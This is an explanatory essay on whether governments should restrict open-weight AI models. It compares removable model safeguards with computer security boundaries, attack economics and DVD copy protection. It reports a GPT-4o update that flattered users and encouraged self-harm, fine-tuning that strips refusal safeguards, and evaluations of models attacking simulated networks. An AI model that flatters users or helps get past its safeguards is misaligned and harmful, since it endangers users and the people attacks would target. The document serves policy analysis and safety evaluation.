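# Removable Safeguards, Security Boundaries and the Case for Restricting Open Model Weights

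## Open model weights and the safeguards that come with them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone can download such a model, run it and alter it. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people reach it only through the provider's service, as with ChatGPT or Claude. Developers of both kinds add safeguards, measures meant to keep people from using a model for harm such as breaking into computers or building a biological weapon. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards. People have disagreed for several years about whether governments should restrict the publication of weights for that reason. The dispute grew much sharper in 2026, when Chinese companies published models close in ability to the best American hosted ones.

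### What a downloader gets

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. It then repeats the calculation for the piece after that. The weights start as random values, and during training a program adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Whatever the model learns about language, facts and reasoning is spread across the weights.

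The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *China Focus* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary external hard drive. Companies often call such releases "open source", but for AI models the phrase mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The training data usually stay private.

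The obvious use of open weights is to run the model. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows the few lines of code needed to load it. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) points out that some open-weight models need specialised machines while others run on a personal device. People who can run a model themselves keep their data on their own machines. They also get a model that stays the same, since no provider can alter or retire it. The UK AI Security Institute stresses this benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

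Someone who downloads a model's weights can also examine every intermediate step of its calculations, while a user of a hosted model sees little more than its answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system near the front of the field.

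Users can also retrain, or fine-tune, an open-weight model by continuing its training on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A team in Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen, and the screen maker BOE adapted Chinese open-weight models to find and repair defects on its production lines. Users can retrain a model to weaken its safeguards in the same way.

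Finally, anyone can pass the files on, altered or not. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A person who wants a copy without safeguards therefore does not need the skill to make one.

Redistribution also makes publication permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone who used the service. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have taken down only its own copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer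 can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can hasten its obsolescence by releasing a safer replacement. Neither step prevents people who already have the old files from keeping them.

### The kinds of safeguard and where they sit

Developers use several kinds of safeguard, usually more than one at a time.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns from | In the weights, as missing knowledge |
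| Training to refuse | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | In the weights, as learned behaviour |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers, and block harmful ones | In separate software around the model |
| Account checks and monitoring | Establish who a user is, watch for misuse, close accounts | In the provider's service |
| Licence terms | Forbid some uses or attach conditions to them | In a legal text that accompanies the files |

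Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard. Unlike the others, it aims to limit what a model can do rather than which requests it will comply with. The UK AI Security Institute rates it as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with an audit in which testers have full access to the weights. Filtering is hard to do well on web-scale text collections, where filters miss harmful pages and remove harmless ones.

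A release from October 2026 gives some idea of what filtering can achieve. Moonshot AI said that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore lowered the score by under ten points, while the new training as a whole raised it by almost fifty. One likely reason the cuts did not have a larger effect is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so cutting new training material could not remove what K3 already knew. Another is that hacking overlaps heavily with defending computers.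 Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit such a skill.

Refusal training is the safeguard most users have encountered, when a model tells them "I can't help with that". Its strictness depends on the developer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran before the model's weights were released. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive operations, so an attacker would have little to remove for this kind of misuse.

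Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models. A developer can publish them with the weights, but the downloader decides whether to run them. The UK AI Security Institute calls them trivial to disable but still considers them useful because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and save work for companies that want to build a safe product on the model.

Account checks and monitoring require a provider between the user and the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When people run downloaded weights themselves, there is no such provider. However, many people use open-weight models without downloading them. On the day the K3 weights appeared, Willison counted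 seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Each could check its own customers, but a customer rejected by all seven could still download the weights.

Licence terms matter mainly to people with something to lose in court. The K3 clause that Willison quotes requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A licence can also forbid cyberattacks, but that is unlikely to deter an attacker.

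### Who the safeguards have to stop

A protection that defeats one adversary may not slow another down at all, so it helps to sort adversaries by skill and resources.

A novice knows little about the field they want to do harm in and has no equipment beyond a personal computer. The UK AI Security Institute grades its hacking tasks by the experience needed to solve them, and its lowest grade, "technical non-expert", fits someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but not security. A technically able individual corresponds to the middle grades, which cover one to ten years of experience in the field, and can rent servers, set up a large model and retrain it.

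A criminal group combines several such people with money and a division of labour. It also attacks repeatedly, so it can reuse one modified copy against many victims. A state has experts of the highest grade (ten or more years of experience), its own computing centres and patience. Some states could train a capable model themselves or try to steal the weights of a hosted one. Published weights probably add least to what a state can do, and a safeguard inside them will hardly delay it.

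Refusals and filters are most likely to stop novices, who also stand to gain the most from a capable model without them. Tests can partly measure how much a model makes up for missing skill. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the chain in one of ten attempts. They concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not carry over to a well-defended company.

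Money is a smaller difference between the four than one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long attempt at such a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The best-documented misuse of open weights so far has also required little expertise from users. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

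### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years the best open-weight models were well behind the best hosted ones, which gave defenders time to prepare, but that margin has shrunk. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and its weights on 27 July. The model ranked third on the general index of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but it was further behind in hacking. It solved 32% of an exploit-writing benchmark, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved in 20 of 41 cases on average. More releases came quickly,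 including GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that its weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

K3 revived a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was showing signs it could ban the most advanced ones. The year before, officials had considered several measures, including an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation had blocked all of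 them. In July, some of Axios' sources still expected something short of a ban, such as procurement rules and public pressure on companies. Dozens of technology firms signed a letter against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei declined to join them but denied wanting a ban. By early August, the White House had left open models out of its AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and what to do about the Chinese ones remained unsettled.

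The case for restricting a model's weights because its safeguards can be removed depends on how much harm people do with modified copies that they could not have done with a hosted model, an older download or an ordinary search engine. Security engineers have long worked with protections that a determined attacker can get past, and they reserve the term "security boundary" for a separation that a system enforces on every access. It is usually easy to show that a safeguard falls short of a boundary, but much harder to establish how much additional harm results.

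## What makes something a security boundary

The idea of a security boundary grew out of a problem the United States Air Force had with shared computers around 1970. To save money, it wanted one machine to serve many people at once, including people not cleared for every secret stored on it. Until then it had mostly protected its computers from outsiders, by locking the building, guarding the communication lines and clearing every user for the most secret file. These measures do not protect against a hostile user who has legitimate access to the machine.

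*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that studied the problem for the Air Force. The panel assumed that a hostile user could write any program and run it on the shared machine. It thought that solving the problem might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent by reducing the need for separate machines and clearances.

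### The reference monitor

The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program (the subjects) and a column for each thing they might use (the objects). Each cell holds the permitted actions, such as read, write or execute. The monitor lets subject s perform an action on object o only if that action appears in their cell, A(s, o). A clerk with only "read" in the cell for the payroll file can look up salaries but cannot change them, whatever program the clerk writes.

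Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that put this idea into practice:

- The mechanism must be tamperproof. If users can alter it, its decisions are worthless.
- The system must invoke it on every access. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too have to be tamperproof and verifiable.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

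Anderson then applied the conditions to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs depended on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not check every access. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, it was far too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and it was not tamperproof, since testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson thought similar criticisms applied to every other commercial system.

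The panel intended the reference monitor to rely on other measures to establish who each user is, guard the building and protect the communication lines. Someone who carries a disk out of the computer room has not defeated the monitor, because it was never meant to stop theft.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that engineers still use. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer drew in 1974 from work on Multics, an early shared system. One principle in the 1975 paper is complete mediation, which means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Azizisearch's encyclopedia entry of the same name lists it beside two related principles. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, much as Anderson demanded.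 Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless somebody has granted it.

A system with complete mediation can allow many accesses, as long as it checks that each one is authorised. This differs from what Saltzer and Schroeder call "complete isolation", in which a system divides its users into compartments with no flow of information or control between them.

### How Microsoft decides what to fix

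Anderson's conditions describe an ideal. A company that maintains a system as large as Windows also needs a rule for deciding which reported flaws to fix. Microsoft publishes its rule as the *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026. The criteria define a security boundary as a "logical separation" between code and data in domains with different levels of trust. The standard example is the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

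Microsoft asks whether each reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify a fix. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance where commercially reasonable. Otherwise, by default it will only consider the flaw for a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how Microsoft has classified the mechanism concerned. It uses three classes.

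| Class | What Microsoft expects of it | Examples | What Microsoft undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Nobody crosses it without authorisation | Separation between users, between programs, between virtual machines | To fix flaws that are severe enough |
| Security feature | Robust protection against a specific threat, with no limitations expected in the design | BitLocker disk encryption, Secure Boot | To fix flaws that are severe enough |
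| Defence-in-depth feature | Additional protection that may have limitations in its design | User Account Control, random memory layout | No fix by default, but possible changes in a later version |

Microsoft says it makes no commitment in the last row because bypassing a defence-in-depth feature is not a direct risk by itself. The attacker also has to get into the device, either by finding a flaw in a boundary or by tricking somebody.

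Microsoft names ten boundaries in its criteria and treats every other component as a non-boundary. Each boundary has a goal that specifies who must not be able to do what. The user boundary, for example, is meant to stop one user from accessing or tampering with another user's code and data without authorisation.

Whether a mechanism is a security boundary depends on whom it has to keep out, and the same person can be trusted for one purpose but not another. Microsoft does not recognise a boundary between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because administrators control the device and can disable security features and uninstall updates. But it does promise to fix flaws that let an administrator extract certain encryption keys, which Windows keeps where the main kernel cannot reach them.

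### A prompt and a virtual machine

Many people use Windows from an administrator account. User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, runs most of their programs with limited rights. When a program needs full rights to make changes to the device, Windows asks the user for permission.

Microsoft classes UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, not a security boundary, even though UAC looks like one, with two levels of trust and a checkpoint between them. Microsoft does not commit to fixing bypasses and pays no bounty for reports of them.

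The reason is UAC's design. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, explains that programs with limited rights and programs with full rights ran under the same account, so they shared files and settings. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog, calls this a major design compromise, because a program with limited rights could influence one with full rights through what they shared. In Windows 7, Microsoft also let some of its own programs gain full rights without a prompt, to interrupt users less often. One public collection now lists 81 ways to bypass UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them in major updates, but others still work on the latest version of Windows 11.

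UAC thus fails two of Anderson's conditions, because Windows skips the prompt for some programs, and the programs that UAC should restrain can interfere with what happens on the other side. UAC is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a prescript, a rule that people have to follow before they get access. A prescript discourages abuse by giving someone a chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

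The separation between virtual machines is a different case. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on part of a physical computer. Cloud companies often run several customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, so a customer may share a processor with a competitor or a criminal. On Windows, a layer of software called Hyper-V runs beneath the virtual machines and gives each its own share of memory. The customers share no accounts or settings. Even someone with full control of one virtual machine has to get through Hyper-V to reach another.

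Anderson's panel considered this arrangement in 1972 as one of two ways to build a secure shared system. The arrangement's main drawback was that users in separate virtual machines might not be able to share data and programs as freely as some applications required.

Microsoft does not treat every kind of compartment as a security boundary. Windows Server Containers also keep applications apart, but they share one kernel. When a machine's tenants may be hostile to each other, Microsoft tells customers to use Hyper-V-isolated containers instead.

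Suppose two researchers each report a flaw to Microsoft. One has found a way for a program with limited rights to gain full rights without a UAC prompt. Because UAC is a defence-in-depth feature, Microsoft may do nothing until a later version of Windows, however reliable the method is. The other has found a way for one virtual machine to read another's memory. That violates the stated goal of a security boundary, so Microsoft assesses the flaw's severity and intends to release a fix if it is severe enough. Neither decision depends on how hard the flaw was to find.

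### How Microsoft reclassified Administrator Protection

Microsoft has since developed a stronger alternative to UAC called Administrator Protection, which it announced in *Administrator protection on Windows 11* (Holdsworth, 2024). Windows creates a hidden administrator account with separate files and settings from the user's own account. When the user approves a task, Windows grants full rights through the hidden account and withdraws them when the task ends. Microsoft also removed nearly all the exceptions that had let programs skip the prompt.

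Holdsworth called the result a new security boundary, said Microsoft would fix any reported security bugs, and warned readers not to confuse it with UAC. Microsoft again called it a new security boundary in its May 2025 guidance to software developers.

For a while Microsoft acted accordingly. It invited a researcher from Google Project Zero to look for weaknesses in a preview version. The researcher found nine ways to gain full rights silently, and Microsoft fixed them all. Microsoft first released the feature in October 2025, then disabled it by 1 December because of a compatibility problem with some applications. Another flaw became public in June 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and issued an official fix, according to STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator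 Protection* (2026).

When Administrator Protection began to return in August 2026, Microsoft no longer called it a boundary. Microsoft wrote in the update notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary". It described the feature as hardening Windows against attacks that raise a program's privileges, and left it off by default. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), from September, describes it in much the same way.

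The design seems to have changed little. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), a manual page updated on the day of the August release, still describes the hidden accounts and the temporary rights. Its passage on separate profiles is almost identical to Holdsworth's, but it no longer ends by calling elevation a security boundary.

Microsoft's update notes give no reason for the change, but one plausible explanation is the work needed to keep the promise. Google Project Zero criticised Microsoft for building the feature through small adjustments to UAC, because the feature inherited almost 20 years of unfixed bypasses. Each could become a flaw that Microsoft had to repair.

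### Construction, difficulty and repair

People who call something a security boundary may be referring to how it is built, how hard it is to defeat, or whether its maker promises to repair it. With Administrator Protection, these properties did not change together. Microsoft stopped calling the feature a security boundary, although its construction stayed roughly the same and the fixes presumably made it harder to defeat. Under Microsoft's servicing criteria, this also ends the commitment to repair it, unless Microsoft adds it to the list of serviced security features.

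A security boundary can have bugs and still be a boundary. Microsoft needs its servicing criteria because people keep finding ways across the boundaries it has named. Such a crossing is a bug because it violates the boundary's stated goal. One of the nine flaws in Administrator Protection came from five Windows behaviours acting together, and the researcher found it hard to say which was the mistake. But the flaw let a program gain full rights without the user's approval, which the feature was meant to prevent, so Microsoft changed Windows to stop it.

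The researcher had noticed years earlier that the underlying behaviour might offer a way past UAC. It was hard to exploit at the time, and the researcher saw no point in reporting it because UAC was not a security boundary. A company's promise to fix flaws in a mechanism can therefore make it harder to defeat over time, because people are more likely to report flaws they expect to be fixed.

On the other hand, a safeguard does not become a boundary just because nobody has defeated it yet. Anderson discussed the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their own computers, and argued that if a team failed, the owner would learn only that the system's security was unknown. The team might have lacked skill or experience, or missed the one flaw that mattered. This was hypothetical at the time, since every known team had succeeded.

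Even a very strong safeguard may not be a security boundary. One example is random memory layout, which Microsoft lists as a defence-in-depth feature. Windows places programs at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker who needs a particular address may have to guess it. If there are N equally likely locations, one guess succeeds with probability 1/N. With a large N, every attacker might fail for years. But when a guess is correct, the randomisation has still worked as intended, so there is no defect to repair.

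Encryption is a less clear-cut case, because an attacker could in principle guess a key too. But designers make keys so long that they can disregard the chance of any adversary guessing correctly. Microsoft can therefore state BitLocker's goal without qualification: nobody can obtain the encrypted data while the device is off. If someone does, Microsoft looks for a flaw rather than attributing it to luck.

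A promise to repair cannot make up for poor construction either. Anderson pointed out that fixing the flaws a tiger team finds gives no assurance that the team found them all, and thought that a system designed without security in mind was unlikely to become secure later. A well-built boundary can also keep working after the promise ends. Microsoft's criteria apply only to versions of Windows that it still supports. When support ends, the kernel still keeps ordinary programs out, but Microsoft no longer undertakes to fix newly discovered flaws.

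### Trust boundaries and a working definition

Security engineers also use the term "trust boundary". In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), asks whether the two terms differ. He quotes Crispin Cowan, who credits Mark Russinovich with the view that a security boundary is a special kind of trust boundary, "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it. Cowan adds that in practice Microsoft reserves the term "security boundary" for trust boundaries it has defended robustly for a long time.

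Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company has committed to defending it. Shostack thinks a company that defines a trust boundary should commit to it, and publicly abandon it if it turns out to be no good. For example, Microsoft gave up UAC as a boundary before releasing it, after members of an internal security team showed that the company could not defend it.

In engineering, a trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust. A security boundary is a separation that the system actually enforces at such a place. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, part of its guidance on secure software development, requires teams to draw diagrams that show all trust boundaries and to list the threats to whatever crosses them. Engineers can mark a trust boundary on a diagram before they have decided how to protect it, and they may never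 protect it well. UAC sits on a trust boundary without being a security boundary. Microsoft's usage seems to fit this distinction. *Hardening administrative actions* (Ajmani, 2026), a post illustrated with a UAC prompt, describes strengthening a "trust boundary".

Shostack's objection is a good reason not to define a security boundary by a company's promise alone, because a company could then create one by announcing it. But a definition based only on how a system is built would include separations that nobody maintains, and it would not distinguish defects from expected limitations. The working definition therefore uses both criteria. A security boundary is a separation between parties with different levels of trust that the system enforces on every access, and whose violation counts as a flaw to be fixed.

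The requirement that a boundary be enforced on every access comes from Anderson and from Saltzer and Schroeder. It rules out a check that the restrained party can alter or switch off, but it does not require a proof of correctness, which would exclude practically everything in Windows. The requirement about flaws means that those responsible for the system treat every unauthorised crossing as a defect and try to repair it. The definition sets no minimum for how much effort an attack must take or how long the mechanism must have survived.

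By this definition, the separation between virtual machines is a boundary and UAC is not. Microsoft publicly stopped classifying Administrator Protection as a boundary in August 2026. Both UAC and Administrator Protection still make an attacker's work harder. A bypassable safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, slower or easier to detect, but that its designers expect a skilled and determined adversary to get past.

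## What a bypassable safeguard is worth

Engineers often build bypassable safeguards on purpose. A bank buys a safe knowing that a skilled crew could cut it open given enough time. The safe still deters casual thieves and delays the others, perhaps until a guard arrives. If the bank keeps little cash in each safe, it also loses less when a thief succeeds. The value of such a safeguard depends largely on how much effort each attacker needs to get past it. When one attacker does the work and shares the result, the others may need almost no effort.

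### Work factor

Security engineers call the time, money and skill needed to defeat a protection its work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare it with a potential attacker's resources, and gave the example of a four-letter password. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without a break to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. A work factor therefore means little unless the attacker and their equipment are specified.

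Saltzer and Schroeder took the idea of a work factor from physical security and thought that it applied only imperfectly to computers. Anyone can count the possible passwords, but trial and error is no use against many other mechanisms. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reports that his team could almost always break a system without trying every key or finding a flaw in the encryption method, because the designers had made mistakes elsewhere. The work factor depends on the easiest attack, which the designer may not know about.

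A search for flaws also costs far more than the successful part of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model looked for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the full search of a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000. An attacker has to pay for the whole search unless they already know where to look.

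### Time, detection and damage

Safes are rated by how long they resist attack. The American testing company UL gives its TL-30 rating to safes whose doors withstand 30 minutes of work by testers with common hand and power tools. That is plenty if an alarm brings guards within ten minutes, but the same safe offers much less protection in a building left empty over a long weekend.

A safe can also reveal that somebody has opened it. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) treats forced, covert and surreptitious opening as separate threats. A forced opening leaves obvious damage, a covert one leaves traces that an expert could find but the owner would miss, and a surreptitious one leaves no traces. A safe that resists drilling for hours may still have a lock that a specialist can open without leaving a trace.

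Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of protection compromise recording. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the next legitimate user will notice. This is useful if the owner can still do something about the loss. An army that knows the enemy has read its plan can draw up another. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the approach would work well for computers, where an intruder usually causes no physical damage and may be able to erase the records of the intrusion. Storing those records on a machine the intruder does not control makes them harder to erase.

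Pay television shows how a designer can limit the damage from a successful attack. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a Microsoft paper by Biddle, England and colleagues, explains that a broadcaster must give every subscriber's receiver the key that unscrambles the signal. With millions of receivers in people's homes, somebody will probably extract the key, so broadcasters change it every few seconds and a stolen key soon becomes useless. A company's exposure also grows with the number of customers who share a key.

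Random memory layout makes an attacker pay for each attempt and gives the defender a chance to notice. A wrong guess about where something is in memory usually crashes the program under attack. Suppose each guess succeeds with probability s, and each failed guess leads to the attacker's detection with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone notices is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

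If s is 1% and d is 5%, this comes to about 17%. If nobody looks into the crashes, d is zero and a patient attacker will eventually succeed, after 100 attempts on average. Even poor detection can make a large difference when attackers have to try many times.

More capable attackers avoid guessing by finding a second flaw that reveals the layout. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. The model also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it failed to turn any of them into a working attack, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel's defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards together.

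### When an attack pays

An attacker who weighs costs and benefits goes ahead when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the bypass plus the expected penalty:

pG > C + qF.

Here G is what success is worth to the attacker and p is the chance of success. C is the cost of the bypass, q is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty for being detected, which might be a prison sentence or just the loss of an account.

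Suppose a fraudster expects to gain $3,000. The bypass costs $500, and there is a 10% chance of detection, with a penalty that the fraudster would pay $20,000 to avoid. The total expected cost is $500 + $2,000 = $2,500, so the attack is profitable. If the defender doubles the cost of the bypass, the total rises to $3,000 and the fraudster only breaks even. If the defender instead doubles the chance of detection, the total rises to $4,500 and the fraudster expects to lose money. Doubling the chance of detection raises the total more because the expected penalty was four times the cost of the bypass. The defender could also reduce the gain, G, for example by capping daily withdrawals per person.

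The rule is a simplification, since people misjudge their chances and some do not calculate at all. For hackers whose own government protects them, F may be close to zero, so only the effort and expense of the bypass deter them. The attacker's alternatives also matter. A lock that makes a burglar give up on one house may protect its owner without making the street safer, because the burglar may try the next house.

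### Class breaks

So far we have assumed that every attacker bears the cost C. With computers, one attacker can often bear it for everyone else. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, explains the difference using door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. With the electronic locks in hotels, someone may find a design flaw that lets them create a key card for every door. If they publish software that does this, people with no skill can open the doors too. An attack that is developed once and then works on every copy of the protected thing is called a class break.

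Suppose that developing the attack costs C and that N people use the result. The average cost per user is then

C/N + f,

where f is what each of them spends on finding and using it. As an illustration, $20,000 of skilled labour spread over 10,000 users comes to $2 each. If the designers make the protection ten times harder to defeat, the share rises to $20, which will still put off very few people. With so many users, a stronger protection helps mainly if it discourages everyone who could do the original work.

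Later users often pay no share of C, because someone may develop the attack out of curiosity or for the reputation and then give it away. Once one capable person decides the attack is worth $20,000 of effort, it becomes available to everyone else, who only have to consider f and the risk of punishment. A modified copy of an open-weight model can spread in the same way, whatever it cost to make.

### Copy protection on DVDs

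The best-known class break of the 1990s concerned films on DVD. Digital films worried the Hollywood studios because people could copy them repeatedly without loss of quality. According to the U.S. District Court in New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the studios adopted a system in 1996 that scrambled each film so that only players with the right keys could show it. Hundreds of manufacturers received licences to build such players, on condition that the output could not be used for copying. By 2000 more than five million American households had scrambled films and a player that contained the means of unscrambling them.

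In September 1999 a fifteen-year-old Norwegian and two online acquaintances worked out the DVD scrambling method and its keys from a licensed player. The keys were so short that a home computer from a few years later could have tried all of the roughly one trillion possibilities in under two weeks, but getting them from the player was quicker. The three wrote a program that unscrambled DVDs, and the Norwegian put it on a personal website. By July 2000 a hacker magazine was listing nearly 500 links to sites that claimed to offer it.

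Using the program took far less skill than writing it. The studios' expert downloaded the program in seconds and unscrambled a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The picture was practically as good as the original.

The system's designers had prepared for a few player keys to leak. The makers of new discs could stop supporting those keys. But in November 1999 a programmer published methods that let people derive every valid player key. Dropping all of them would have made new discs unplayable in the players that customers already owned, and the studios could not change the discs they had already sold. Biddle and colleagues call such a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks and give DVD scrambling as the prime example.

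The District Court compared the spread of the program to an epidemic. A publisher can stop a book pirate by tracing the copies to the press and shutting it down, much as the authorities can end an outbreak from a poisoned well by closing the well. But the program spread like a disease that passes from person to person, which continues after doctors have found the first patient. Everyone who downloaded the program could pass on a perfect copy, so shutting down the original website would have achieved little. The court barred the magazine from posting the program or linking to it, under a law that protects even weak copy controls.

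The break did not immediately lead everyone to copy films. An unscrambled film took up at least 4.3 gigabytes, far too much for most home connections of the time. People could compress it to fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar, but the studios' expert then needed 10 to 20 hours to synchronise the sound with the picture. The expert also traded *Sleepless in Seattle* for *The Matrix* with a stranger from a chat room, and the exchange took about six hours. Biddle and colleagues thought only a very determined or price-sensitive person would download a film when a rental cost a few dollars. They also noted that DVDs had succeeded far beyond the industry's expectations.

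The copy protection caused none of this friction, and much of it was temporary. Once one person had synchronised a film, others could copy the finished version without repeating the work. Faster connections later shortened the downloads.

The court case also shows that it is much easier to prove a protection has failed than to prove the failure caused harm. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using the program to unscramble a particular film and then sending it over the internet. The court accepted indirect evidence, including the chat room exchange and the many advertisements for unscrambled films that appeared after the program's release. This evidence makes some harm very likely, but it does not establish how many sales the studios lost.

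### When friction lasts

The DVD program worked on disc after disc with little extra effort, and its users ran little risk of detection. The table compares a bypass like this with one that takes new work for every target, that the defender can detect, and that stops working after four weeks, when the maker fixes the protection. Both bypasses cost $20,000 to develop, and all the figures are illustrative.

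| Cost to each user | Copyable bypass that nobody can repair | Bypass with work per target, detection and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the development cost | $2 (10,000 users) | $50 (400 users before the repair) |
| Finding and using it | $3 | $150 |
| Expected penalty | About $0 | $200 (5% chance of a $4,000 penalty) |
| Total | $5 | $400 |

Someone who expects to gain $100 would use the first bypass but not the second. Attackers also have to start again after each repair. If they need a new $20,000 bypass every four weeks, they spend $260,000 a year to keep their access, while the developers of the copyable bypass spend $20,000 once.

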